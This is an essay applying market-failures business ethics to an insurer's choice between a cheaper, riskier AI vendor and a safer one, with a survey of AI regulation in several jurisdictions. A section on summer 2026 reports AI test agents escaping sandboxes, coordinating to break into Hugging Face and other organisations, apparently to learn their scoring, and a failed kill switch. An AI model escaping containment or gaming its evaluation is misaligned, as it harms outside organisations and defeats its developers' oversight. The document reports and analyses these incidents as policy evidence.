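If the contract does add the harm, the insurer can still object that it did not produce that harm, since the vendor decides how much to spend on safeguards. Heath's wording gives the insurer some support, at least as Mejia and Mass summarise the 2023 book. Firms must avoid or minimise the *production* of negative externalities, whereas their duty about information covers exploiting gaps as well as creating them. Heath also permits firms, without reservation, to decide in their own interest how much to buy and what price to pay.

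But that permission concerns quantities and prices, not the choice of a careless vendor over a careful one. According to the same review, Heath also holds a broader principle that when a market fails, an ethical business person must not make the failure worse or take advantage of it. This principle could easily cover buyers. Endörfer and Larue think the theory has to apply to people other than managers, because even if managers behaved well, markets would not tend towards efficiency if everyone else exploited market failures. Rauterberg likewise criticises the 2014 book for rethinking the ethics of managers while neglecting those of owners and consumers.

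There is also a principled reason to include buyers. A buyer is permitted to consider only price and quality because the price already reflects the cost to other people. If the price leaves out $0.30m of harm, she no longer has that reason to ignore it, even though someone else caused the omission.

Buyers usually profit from the omission as well. Economists use the term tax incidence for the question of who really bears a tax, which may not be the person who sends the money to the government. Suppose the government imposes a small charge *t* on each unit of a product with price *p*, and the price to buyers rises by *x*. Sellers then keep *t* − *x* less than before. Let *Ed* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and let *Es* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sales offered fall when sellers receive 1% less. Demand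 falls by the fraction *Ed* × *x*/*p*, and supply by the fraction *Es* × (*t* − *x*)/*p*. In a competitive market the two must fall equally, so:

*x*/*t* = *Es*/(*Es* + *Ed*)

If *Es* is 2 and *Ed* is 0.5, buyers bear 80 cents of every dollar of the charge. If the two values are swapped, they bear 20 cents. Buyers keep that money when there is no charge. They would gain nothing from its absence only if supply were completely fixed or if the slightest rise in price would make them all leave. The insurer's case assumes the opposite extreme, in which vendors sell at cost and their cost per customer does not change with the number they serve. These vendors have no margin to cover a charge, so buyers pay all of it.

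The formula is only a rough guide to frontier AI, where a few vendors have considerable power over prices. A would also struggle to pass on a charge that fell much more heavily on it than on B, because its customers could switch. Still, buyers of AI as a group probably gain at least something when vendors do not pay for the harm they cause.

A buyer can gain from a market failure without exploiting it. Otherwise, nearly everyone who buys petrol would be exploiting one. Heath's idea that firms may do only what they could do under perfect competition suggests asking whether the purchase would still make sense if the price included the harm. Rauterberg uses an estimate of $85 for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. A gallon of petrol releases roughly nine kilograms, so including the harm would add about 75 cents to its price. A nurse driving to work at a hospital would still make the trip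 at that price, but someone driving across town to save a dollar on milk might not.

The insurer's choice of A fails this test because A is the better buy only because its price leaves out the harm. On this reading, the market failures approach requires a firm to choose an AI vendor as if each vendor's price included the harm the contract adds. Heath did not draw this conclusion, and someone who takes the word "production" literally will reject it. But it fits his reason for allowing self-interest in markets better than a rule that binds only sellers does.

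It is also a fairly modest demand in this case. Rauterberg thinks Heath's theory is utopian, and imagines ExxonMobil adding the full cost of carbon to its prices, after which its shareholders would soon replace the management. The insurer would give up $100,000 a year out of a gain of $500,000, which is unlikely to cost anyone their job. (Whether it has an excuse if all its competitors choose A is another matter.)

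The larger problem is estimating the harm. Mejia and Mass complain that few managers have the training in economics, political theory and moral philosophy needed to recognise an objectionable market failure. The insurer only has to judge whether A adds at least $100,000 more harm than B, but its staff may be unable to do even that.

### Moriarty's objections

Moriarty's first complaint is that Heath appeals to Pareto efficiency but relies on a different standard. Switching from A to B would cost the insurer $100,000, and switching from B to A would harm outsiders. Neither switch is a Pareto improvement, so Pareto's standard gives no reason to prefer either option. Kaldor-Hicks efficiency favours B, because it counts a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The outsiders gain $250,000 from the switch to B, so they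 could pay the insurer its $100,000 and still come out ahead. Moriarty thinks Heath should say that Kaldor-Hicks is his standard, since almost any real situation is Pareto efficient and there is little to admire in achieving that.

Blunden replies that Heath applies Pareto's standard to the price system, not to each step that improves it. Breaking up a monopoly hurts the monopolist, but it helps prices reflect scarcity, and such prices allow the largest number of exchanges that benefit both sides. This explains how Heath can keep the word "Pareto", but some people still lose, and a buyer has to decide how much their losses matter.

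Suppose A improves its safeguards until the harm falls to $0.14m. Society now gains $0.36m from A, compared with $0.35m from B. By the Kaldor-Hicks standard the insurer may choose A, although outsiders bear $90,000 more risk than with B and nobody compensates them. Rawls opposed this kind of adding up across different people. Cohen and Peterson argue that Heath's defence of markets is fundamentally an argument from good consequences, and that we should weigh it against other moral considerations. McMahon allows for this by letting ordinary principles such as "do no harm" sometimes override efficiency. Heath says that efficiency rules are "pretty much all there is" to the ethics of market transactions, but Moriarty notes that Heath does not explain the qualification "pretty much".

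Moriarty's other objection uses the general theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that when a market already has one imperfection, removing another may make the result less efficient. For example, a government that subsidises coal, oil and gas might do better to subsidise solar power as well than to end only one of the existing subsidies. A firm may therefore do harm by avoiding every market failure it can.

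This can happen to the insurer. Suppose A's harm is again $0.30m, but A has few rivals and charges $1.0m for a service that costs it $0.80m to provide. The extra $0.20m is profit for A, and it counts towards the total gain because A is part of society. Choosing A now produces a total gain of $0.40m, against $0.35m from B. If A faced a charge of $0.30m and passed it on in full, the insurer would still choose B, leaving society $50,000 worse off.

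Heath offers what he calls a "bottom-up" answer to this problem. He thinks we can begin with particular exchanges, each of which benefits the people who make it, and use the conditions of perfect competition as rules of thumb about which ways of making money are likely to be illegitimate. Moriarty replies that customers who still buy from two price-fixing firms also benefit, so looking at exchanges one at a time cannot explain what is wrong with price-fixing. Similarly, the insurer and A both gain from their contract while strangers bear the risk. If Heath looks instead at the effects on everyone, the problem of the second best returns. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, also denies that the approach applies to real markets.

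Blunden replies that the duties need only be right in general. Rules in applied ethics rarely give the best result every time, and in reasonably competitive markets, polluting and price-fixing usually make things worse. He adds that where the theory of the second best causes the most trouble, as with roads, sewers and power grids, governments run monopolies or control prices instead of relying on competition, so the markets that remain are those where Heath's rules work best.

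This reply works well for steel or wheat, but less well for frontier AI. Developers spend heavily on training a model before it has any customers, and then serve each additional customer for much less than the average cost. In this respect AI is more like a power grid than a wheat market, but governments do not generally set its prices as they do for electricity. According to Mejia and Mass, Heath concedes that his account applies best to commodity markets. Young (2021) also objects, in *Against Paretianism*, that the theory uses a static idea of efficiency. The insurer's one-year calculation leaves out whatever A or B might do with the money to improve later models.

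An AI buyer should therefore treat Heath's duty as a presumption and rely on it more when the difference in harm is large compared with the vendors' prices and profits. In the last example, choosing B was wrong because A's hidden profit outweighed the remaining advantage of B's better safeguards. If A added $2m of expected harm, B would be better for society even if A's service cost nothing to provide.

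## Is the regulators' part of the work being done?

The insurer's executive can leave safety to regulators only if regulators are looking after it, and Heath also asks more of firms where the law works badly. It does not settle the matter that regulation is "in force". The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its duties will not apply until December 2027 or later. It is more useful to ask five questions about a set of rules:

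1. Coverage: does a rule deal with severe harm to outsiders, such as the hospital, as well as harm to customers?
2. Binding force: must vendors obey it?
3. Checking: does anyone independent of the vendor find out whether it obeys?
4. Penalties: would breaking the rule cost a vendor more than it saves?
5. Reach: does the rule apply to vendors and harms in other countries?

American car regulation does well on most of these questions, since NHTSA tests some cars itself and can order a recall, but its coverage of pedestrians is weak. One bad answer can also undermine several good ones. For example, a large fine does little to deter a vendor who expects nobody to check.

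### Agents that left their tests

Events in the summer of 2026 provide a real test case for the questions. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. Developers test whether their agents can break into computer systems, normally in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from everyone else's machines.

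Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

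On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, dating back to April, that it had set up wrongly. More reports followed in September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of that month, also lists containment failures at Google and Meta. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, and OpenAI then disclosed incidents involving US federal agencies. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Fladgate also repeats an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret because it covers everything from escapes to agents that prompted themselves.

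Hugging Face and the other organisations had to find the intruders, close the gaps and work out what the agents had touched. They had not agreed to take part in the tests, and the developers got the results. This is the kind of externality Heath's theory covers, and because the break-ins happened, nobody has to estimate a remote probability to see it. The incidents also show that a developer may not know for days or months that it has harmed somebody.

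Customers can learn much less from these incidents about the products on sale. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, told IT Brief UK that controls can fail when developers relax safeguards in the laboratory or monitor too slowly, but that responsible laboratories should still run such tests. The insurer would buy a finished service with its safeguards switched on and, ideally, access to little besides claims files. The incidents don't imply that this service is likely to attack a hospital. They also can't be used to rank vendors, because a developer that looks hard for escapes and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

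A test that goes wrong does the same damage whether the vendor has a hundred customers or two thousand, which makes it harder to calculate what the insurer's contract adds. The harm also occurs before there is anything to buy, when several of the laws below do not yet apply.

### Five legal systems in December 2026

| | Coverage | Binding force | Checking | Penalties | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
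| EU | Severe risks from the most capable models; lawyers dispute whether it includes escapes during tests | Yes | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and has begun asking questions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; limits on sales | Any developer that sells in the EU |
| US federal government | No frontier AI statute | No; the White House accord is voluntary | Auditors whom companies have promised to appoint | None specific to frontier safety | None specific to frontier safety |
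| US states | Catastrophic risks in California; New York's law starts in January 2027 | Yes, in states with a law | Incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1m per violation in California | Out-of-state developers, but hard to enforce abroad |
| UK | No frontier AI statute | No | A government institute tests models with developers' cooperation | None specific to frontier developers | Testing of foreign models, if they give access |
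| China | Mostly harmful content in services for the public | Yes | Security assessments and filings for some services | Orders to correct or suspend a service | Foreign services offered to the public in China |

In the table, each government gets credit for powers it has hardly used. Only the EU has an entry under every heading, and even its entry under "checking" is mostly a promise.

### The European Union

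The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to do damage across the whole EU market. Their developers must assess and reduce such risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to evaluate a model, restrict access to the market and fine a developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

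The Commission's AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than thirty companies, concerned copyright and training data, so the large number of recipients does not show that the safety inquiry is large. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

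On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

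The European Commission learns of break-ins from newspapers, so it is not yet doing for AI buyers what NHTSA does for drivers. It is nevertheless asking the right questions, and developers who answer misleadingly risk a fine. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to advise them. But there are far fewer frontier developers than car factories, so 40 people could examine each developer fairly closely if they had the access and the skill.

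Access may be the harder problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used and how its models scored in evaluations. Carmakers also declare that their own products comply, but anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, whereas an inspector can't buy an unreleased model to test.

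The fines are large but may not be large enough to deter vendors. Suppose again, with invented figures, that vendor A has revenue of $2bn a year from 2,000 customers who each pay as much as the insurer. If B's safeguards cost $100,000 more per customer each year, A saves about $200m a year by doing without them. The maximum fine is 3% of $2bn, or $60m, so even if the Commission imposed it every year, A would be $140m ahead. The power to restrict sales is a greater threat, because if a quarter of A's customers are in Europe, A could lose $500m of revenue.

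The incidents also raise a difficulty about what the EU AI Act covers. The Act's *Recital 25* says it should not apply to product-oriented testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during such a test. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), thinks it plainly does not. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will leave testing alone, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

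The wording seems to favour Scannell, since a model that breaks out of a laboratory has not obviously gone on sale. The Commission has better arguments in some cases. If the escaped model was already on the market, the test did not come before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally. Neither argument covers a wholly new model that has been used only in tests. A model may be most dangerous at this stage, because its developer knows least about it.

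The EU also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and the pricing of life and health insurance, including some duties for the organisations that use the systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The delay matters to people whom an insurer's software might treat unfairly, but less to a hospital that a vendor's other customers might attack, because the rules for general-purpose models already apply and cover that danger.

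### The United States

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The most important bill for frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. It would cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

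Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, meaning federal law or policy that overrides state laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a House proposal for this from June. So far, the attempts to override state laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a plan under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, which may help her version. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,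 Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to it.

Meanwhile, the federal government relies on promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. If the auditors are good, the accord could provide better checking than any American law now in operation. But a company can leave the accord without breaking the law, so it fails on binding force.

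California has gone further with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek fines of up to $1m per violation. Vendor A saves $200m a year, so it would have to commit at least 200 violations a year before fines cancelled the saving.

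SB 53 is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital that killed a patient and cost $300m would fall below that threshold. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only costs another company money may not have to be reported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Each developer writes the plan it must follow, so a careless company can commit to less than a cautious one, and buyers still face the differences between vendors that they hoped the law would remove.

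As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers under state supervision, and its AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. Neither version required developers to undergo an audit. Illinois's SB 315 does require audits, but only from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Like SB 53, it relies heavily on what developers disclose.

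These states' rules still protect people elsewhere. A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and a more dangerous one for Ohio, so an insurer in Ohio benefits from rules that Ohio has not passed. European rules also protect people elsewhere, provided the developer changes the model itself and not just its terms of sale in Europe.

### Britain and China

Britain shows the difference between understanding frontier AI and having the power to regulate it. Its AI Security Institute employs over a hundred technical experts and tests frontier models, but the government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI. In October the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created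 an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

The UK government has inspectors but does not yet have the law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports plans to amend a cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She adds that a duty to report might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. A hospital would then have to tell the government about an attack, while the company whose AI agent carried it out might not.

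The institute's access to the newest models also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had stopped testing bodies outside the United States from seeing them, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that British testing has only recently resumed. Britain can hardly guarantee a model's safety to its own buyers if another government can stop it from examining the model.

China's rules bind companies more firmly but have a different aim. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mostly concern prohibited content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an insurer's internal claims system or most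 laboratory tests. A government framework from September 2025 discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, but it is only guidance. A Chinese model may therefore have passed a strict official assessment without anyone having checked whether it could help an attacker abroad.

### The case for leaving things as they are

Existing law may do more than all this suggests. Companies that injure people through carelessness must usually pay for it, whether or not a statute mentions AI. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Liability has an advantage because a court can decide who should pay without having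 to predict how an agent will escape. It can also apply to testing, which the EU's rules may not cover.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that vendor A's model will cause a disaster costing $300bn. The expected loss is $300m, and A should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. But if A is worth $20bn, that is the most it can lose in court, so its expected loss is only $20m, and even a perfect court would leave it with far too little reason to be careful. Insurance could help if the law required A to carry enough of it. For smaller harms, the difficulty is usually proof. A victim must discover whose AI agent broke in, and a computer crime law written for human intruders may require knowledge or intent that is hard to prove when no employee planned the attack.

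The case against premature rules is stronger than the figures usually cited for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. About $561bn of this is extra tax revenue that the trade group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is little help in deciding whether a law about catastrophic risks is worth having.

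A more serious worry is that legislators will require the wrong precautions. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late. Small firms may also find it hardest to comply with many different state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that leading developers who ask for regulation along with exemptions from competition law are protecting their position, which he calls "moat digging". If he is right, a law that looks strict might leave buyers with fewer vendors and no more safety. These arguments are strongest against detailed technical requirements, which soon go out of date, and much weaker against requiring a company to report that its agents have broken into someone's computers.

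Developers have also acted without a law requiring it. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the improvement of frontier models. Fladgate reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta considered coordination unnecessary because he thought laboratories already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

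Cancelling a release probably costs a large developer more than any fine a state has yet threatened, so it would be unfair to treat these pauses as mere publicity. METR's account of the July attack is also far more detailed than anything a regulator has published about it. But the pauses came after outsiders had been harmed, and each company decided when its own pause would end. A buyer may reasonably count the pauses as evidence about a particular vendor, but they do not show that anyone will stop the next vendor, which may be less cautious or shorter of money.

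### Four kinds of gap

"The regulators aren't doing their job" can therefore mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes there is no rule because nobody foresaw the problem. Scannell says that the AI Act's drafters "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. No legislature weighed Hugging Face's interests against those of developers and decided that Hugging Face should bear the harm. In such cases, the lack of a rule is not evidence of what the public would accept.

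In other cases a legislature has considered a rule and decided against it, or weakened one it had. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act this May with a law based on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains that the new law removes important testing requirements. In Utah, a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. These are at least decisions, though whether they bind buyers is a separate question about authority.

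Congress's position is harder to determine because it has held no final vote on the FRONTIER Act. Its inaction may reflect disagreement, lack of time or a wish to see what the states do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote left the states free to act, so it would be odd to cite it as proof that Americans had chosen to have no rules.

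A third possibility is that good rules exist but nobody enforces them. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. In late November 2026, less than four months after gaining the power to fine, the Commission was still gathering information, which is normal for a regulator at that stage. A buyer can still use an unenforced rule, because it describes what a legislature thought vendors owed to other people. She could ask A whether it complies, without having to invent her own standard.

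Finally, some rules cannot prevent the danger even when regulators enforce them honestly. British inspectors have no authority over a laboratory in California. Narayan notes that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself from them. Once people have copied such a model, a regulator cannot recall it as NHTSA would recall a car. Dealing with this would take agreements between governments or better defences at the hospital, since more inspectors would not help much.

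The insurer may face several of these gaps in one purchase. If it is in Munich and worries that A's customers will misuse the model, a binding rule applies, but its enforcement is in doubt. The same rule may not cover A's tests of unreleased models. If the insurer is in Salt Lake City, Utah's legislature considered a frontier AI bill but didn't pass it, though the insurer's vendors are subject to California and EU rules. The insurer's executive would be right that regulators are working on AI safety, but the law has not dealt with the difference between A and B.

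## Does the buyer's freedom lapse when regulation is weak?

Several philosophers think that when a public authority leaves its work undone, this changes what buyers and firms may do. The insurer's executive could accept that the law has gaps and still ask why they should matter to the company. The insurer didn't draft the AI Act or hold up a bill in Congress, so people should presumably complain to the authority instead.

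### Shopping without just institutions

Hassoun makes the argument about buyers most directly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions can secure justice more effectively than people acting alone, and at less cost to each of them.
2. People live freer and better lives if they can give most of their attention to their own affairs.
3. So under just institutions, people should generally be free to choose as they like within the rules.
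4. Buying is a choice like any other.
5. So under just institutions, people may generally buy as they like within the rules.
6. Many actual states allow purchases that are morally wrong.
7. So in those states, buyers must avoid the wrong purchases themselves.

She takes the first two steps from the debate about Rawls and doesn't claim to defend them fully. In her account, just institutions prohibit or discourage purchases that violate rights, and they can also correct the bad effects of lawful purchases. If people boycotted renewable electricity, for example, the government could tax electricity from other sources. Households could then choose an electricity tariff without working out its effect on the climate.

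Step 7 depends on some purchases being wrong whatever the law says, so it doesn't follow from the first five steps. Hassoun thinks we may not buy clothes from five-year-olds when better options exist, even if people deliberate and conclude that we may. A ban on child labour doesn't create this duty, but it makes the duty hard to break by accident. So when institutions fail, buyers mainly lose the assurance that a lawful purchase is innocent, rather than losing a permission and gaining new duties.

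The insurer therefore has to ask whether buying from A would be wrong for some reason other than the state of the law. Besides child labour, poverty and environmental damage, Hassoun's reasons include violations of basic rights or liberties, harm to political equality and the weakening of fair labour standards. She does not claim that her list is complete. She adds that buyers contribute to rights violations by supporting firms that commit them.

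Her argument is not about AI, and vendor A does not fit the list neatly. An attack that shuts down a hospital violates the patients' rights, but a criminal commits it, and A has only been careless. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit better, because the developers' own agents entered other people's systems. If a developer violates rights when its carelessness leads to such a break-in, its customers support a firm that violates rights. However, several of the leading developers have had such failures, and a constraint that excluded nearly all of them would not help the insurer choose between two vendors.

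The account also limits what may stand in for a regulator. Hassoun compares the Workers' Rights Consortium, which audits factories independently, with the Fair Labor Association, which lets companies control the monitoring of their own factories. Critics say the association undermines workers' campaigns for better conditions. If the critics are right, Hassoun concludes, consumers must not support the association, even if they sincerely believe it does good. Similarly, an insurer that relies on a vendor's safety certificate should find out who did the checking.

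Hussain defends price-and-quality buying, but he too attaches a condition. According to Hassoun, Hussain allows people to buy on price alone at least where markets are reasonably well managed, with measures to limit inequality and protect wages. Those measures have little to do with dangerous products, but someone who accepts his condition would find it hard to explain how a market can be well managed when its prices leave out the harm from attacks on hospitals.

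Hassoun argues that gaps in governance tend to persist and that delay can make a good result impossible. The argument was a reply to a suggestion about logging, but it also applies to a defender of the executive who might say that regulators are merely late and that buyers should wait. A law that protects an ancient forest achieves nothing if loggers have already cut the forest down. The same is true of a law against distributing a dangerous model that thousands of people have already copied.

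### The state's side of the bargain

In *Justice Failure*, Abraham Singer makes a parallel argument about firms, comparing business to football. Telling players not to tackle because it hurts would be silly, since tackling is part of a game that we have reasons to allow. But if the rules leave players with lasting head injuries, the game no longer meets the standards that justify it. Heath allows firms to compete for profit without pursuing equality because a welfare state is supposed to do that. Singer says there is a "justice failure" when the state could have moved towards greater equality and did not. He argues that firms can then no longer defend their indifference to equality by pointing to the state.

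As Blunden summarises the view, managers have further duties when the state depends too much on special interests, enforces rights and opportunities unequally, or leaves wealth badly distributed. For example, they should not use political donations to get around the democratic process, and they should pay more than the market wage where that wage would be intolerable in a just society.

Singer's argument is about equality, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to AI safety. One difficulty is explaining why this particular firm should take on the work the state has left unfinished. Blunden reports that Singer gives a practical reason, which is that corporations have the power and influence to do something about it. That may be true of a bank that buys AI for fifty thousand employees, but it is less obviously true of an insurer that supplies 0.05% of A's revenue.

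If regulators don't make A's product safe, the job passes to A before it passes to the insurer, since A built the product and knows most about it. Heath's theory already requires A to minimize its externalities. The insurer has to choose between a safer and a more dangerous vendor only because both the regulator and A have failed. Customers might then acquire a duty because their payments reward A for its failure, but that is an extra premise, which Singer's argument about the state does not supply.

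Blunden objects to Singer's argument on other grounds. Singer thinks Heath's division implicitly rests on the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to this theorem, a perfectly competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, if the state first redistributes what people own. Real markets don't meet the theorem's conditions, so Singer concludes that the division lacks support in practice.

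Blunden replies that Heath openly says the conditions never hold. He thinks the division rests on the more modest claim that governments can usually achieve equality with less waste than firms can. Heath supposes, for instance, that collecting a dollar of tax costs about 15 cents in administration and lost trade, although Blunden notes that other estimates are much higher. On this view the division is "more like a heuristic than a law", and it can still hold when the state is far from perfect.

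This is a good answer to the claim that the division fails as soon as reality departs from theory, but a weaker answer to the question of what to do in the meantime. A tax that a parliament could collect cheaply does nothing for the poor until the parliament passes it. A regulator would be better than any insurer at judging AI models, which is an excellent reason to want one, but the hospital isn't protected until a regulator actually judges them.

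### Which kind of duty is AI safety?

Blunden's more useful contribution is to sort the duties that people might assign to managers by their effect on efficiency.

Some duties have a dual justification, because both efficiency and equality support them. Lobbying for subsidies at competitors' expense wastes resources and corrupts politics, so Heath and Singer both condemn it. Blunden calls other duties "market foreign". Only justice supports these, but a firm can carry them out without making the market less efficient. One is the duty not to lobby in ways that are unjust but not wasteful. "Market antithetical" duties serve justice but make the market less efficient. Blunden includes paying a living wage here if it is higher than a competitive market would pay.

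Blunden would add the market-foreign duties to Heath's list because they don't reduce efficiency. He thinks we should hesitate over the antithetical ones and settle the trade-off democratically. He says the classification depends on evidence, because the same policy can fall into different categories in different places. Affirmative action in hiring, for example, may waste resources in one labour market and bring overlooked talent into use in another.

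He does not discuss AI, but his scheme can cover it. When the insurer pays $100,000 more for B and spares outsiders $250,000 of expected harm, its choice has a dual justification. Choosing B is efficient because the harm avoided is greater than the extra cost, and justice supports it because people have a claim to physical safety. If A instead improves its safeguards until choosing B would avoid only $90,000 of harm, choosing B wastes $10,000, and a duty to choose it would be market antithetical.

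As an example of a market-foreign duty, suppose vendors A and B cost the same and carry the same expected harm, but the attacks A misses mostly hit small rural hospitals with no security staff, while those B misses mostly hit large banks. The insurer's choice of vendor makes no difference to efficiency, but justice gives it a reason to pick B and spare the hospitals.

AI safety therefore has no permanent place in the scheme. As regulators force careless vendors to improve, the difference between A and B shrinks, and a duty to pay extra for B goes from efficient to inefficient. This explains why weak regulation matters to a buyer. The insurer can follow the same principle throughout, avoiding harm to outsiders when doing so costs less than the harm, but under good regulation that principle seldom requires it to do anything.

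### Can Heath's duties survive in a bad market?

Heath's theory ought to be most useful where the law has not corrected a market failure. In such cases, he writes, firms "should behave as though market conditions were perfectly competitive". Some critics think this instruction is worthless in real markets.

Steinberg starts from the problem of the second best, which is that removing one market imperfection can make the market less efficient if others remain. He concludes that Heath's approach yields no substantive ethical guidelines.

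Steinberg's premise supports only the conclusion that Heath's duties will sometimes backfire. To show that the duties give no guidance, he would also need to show that they backfire so often, or so unpredictably, that a firm does no better by following them than by ignoring them. Endörfer and Larue quote Heath's later view that exploiting market failures is "almost always bad". That is a claim about how markets usually work, and economists would have to test it market by market.

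Steinberg's conclusion would not help the executive even if it were correct. Heath derives both the permission to seek profit and the limits on it from the same argument about efficiency. Endörfer and Larue say his market ethic weakens everyday moral obligations and sometimes removes them. If that ethic doesn't apply to the market for frontier AI, the insurer loses the permission along with the limits, and its everyday obligations apply in full again. Under those obligations, a company that pays a careless supplier because it is cheaper would have to justify its choice.

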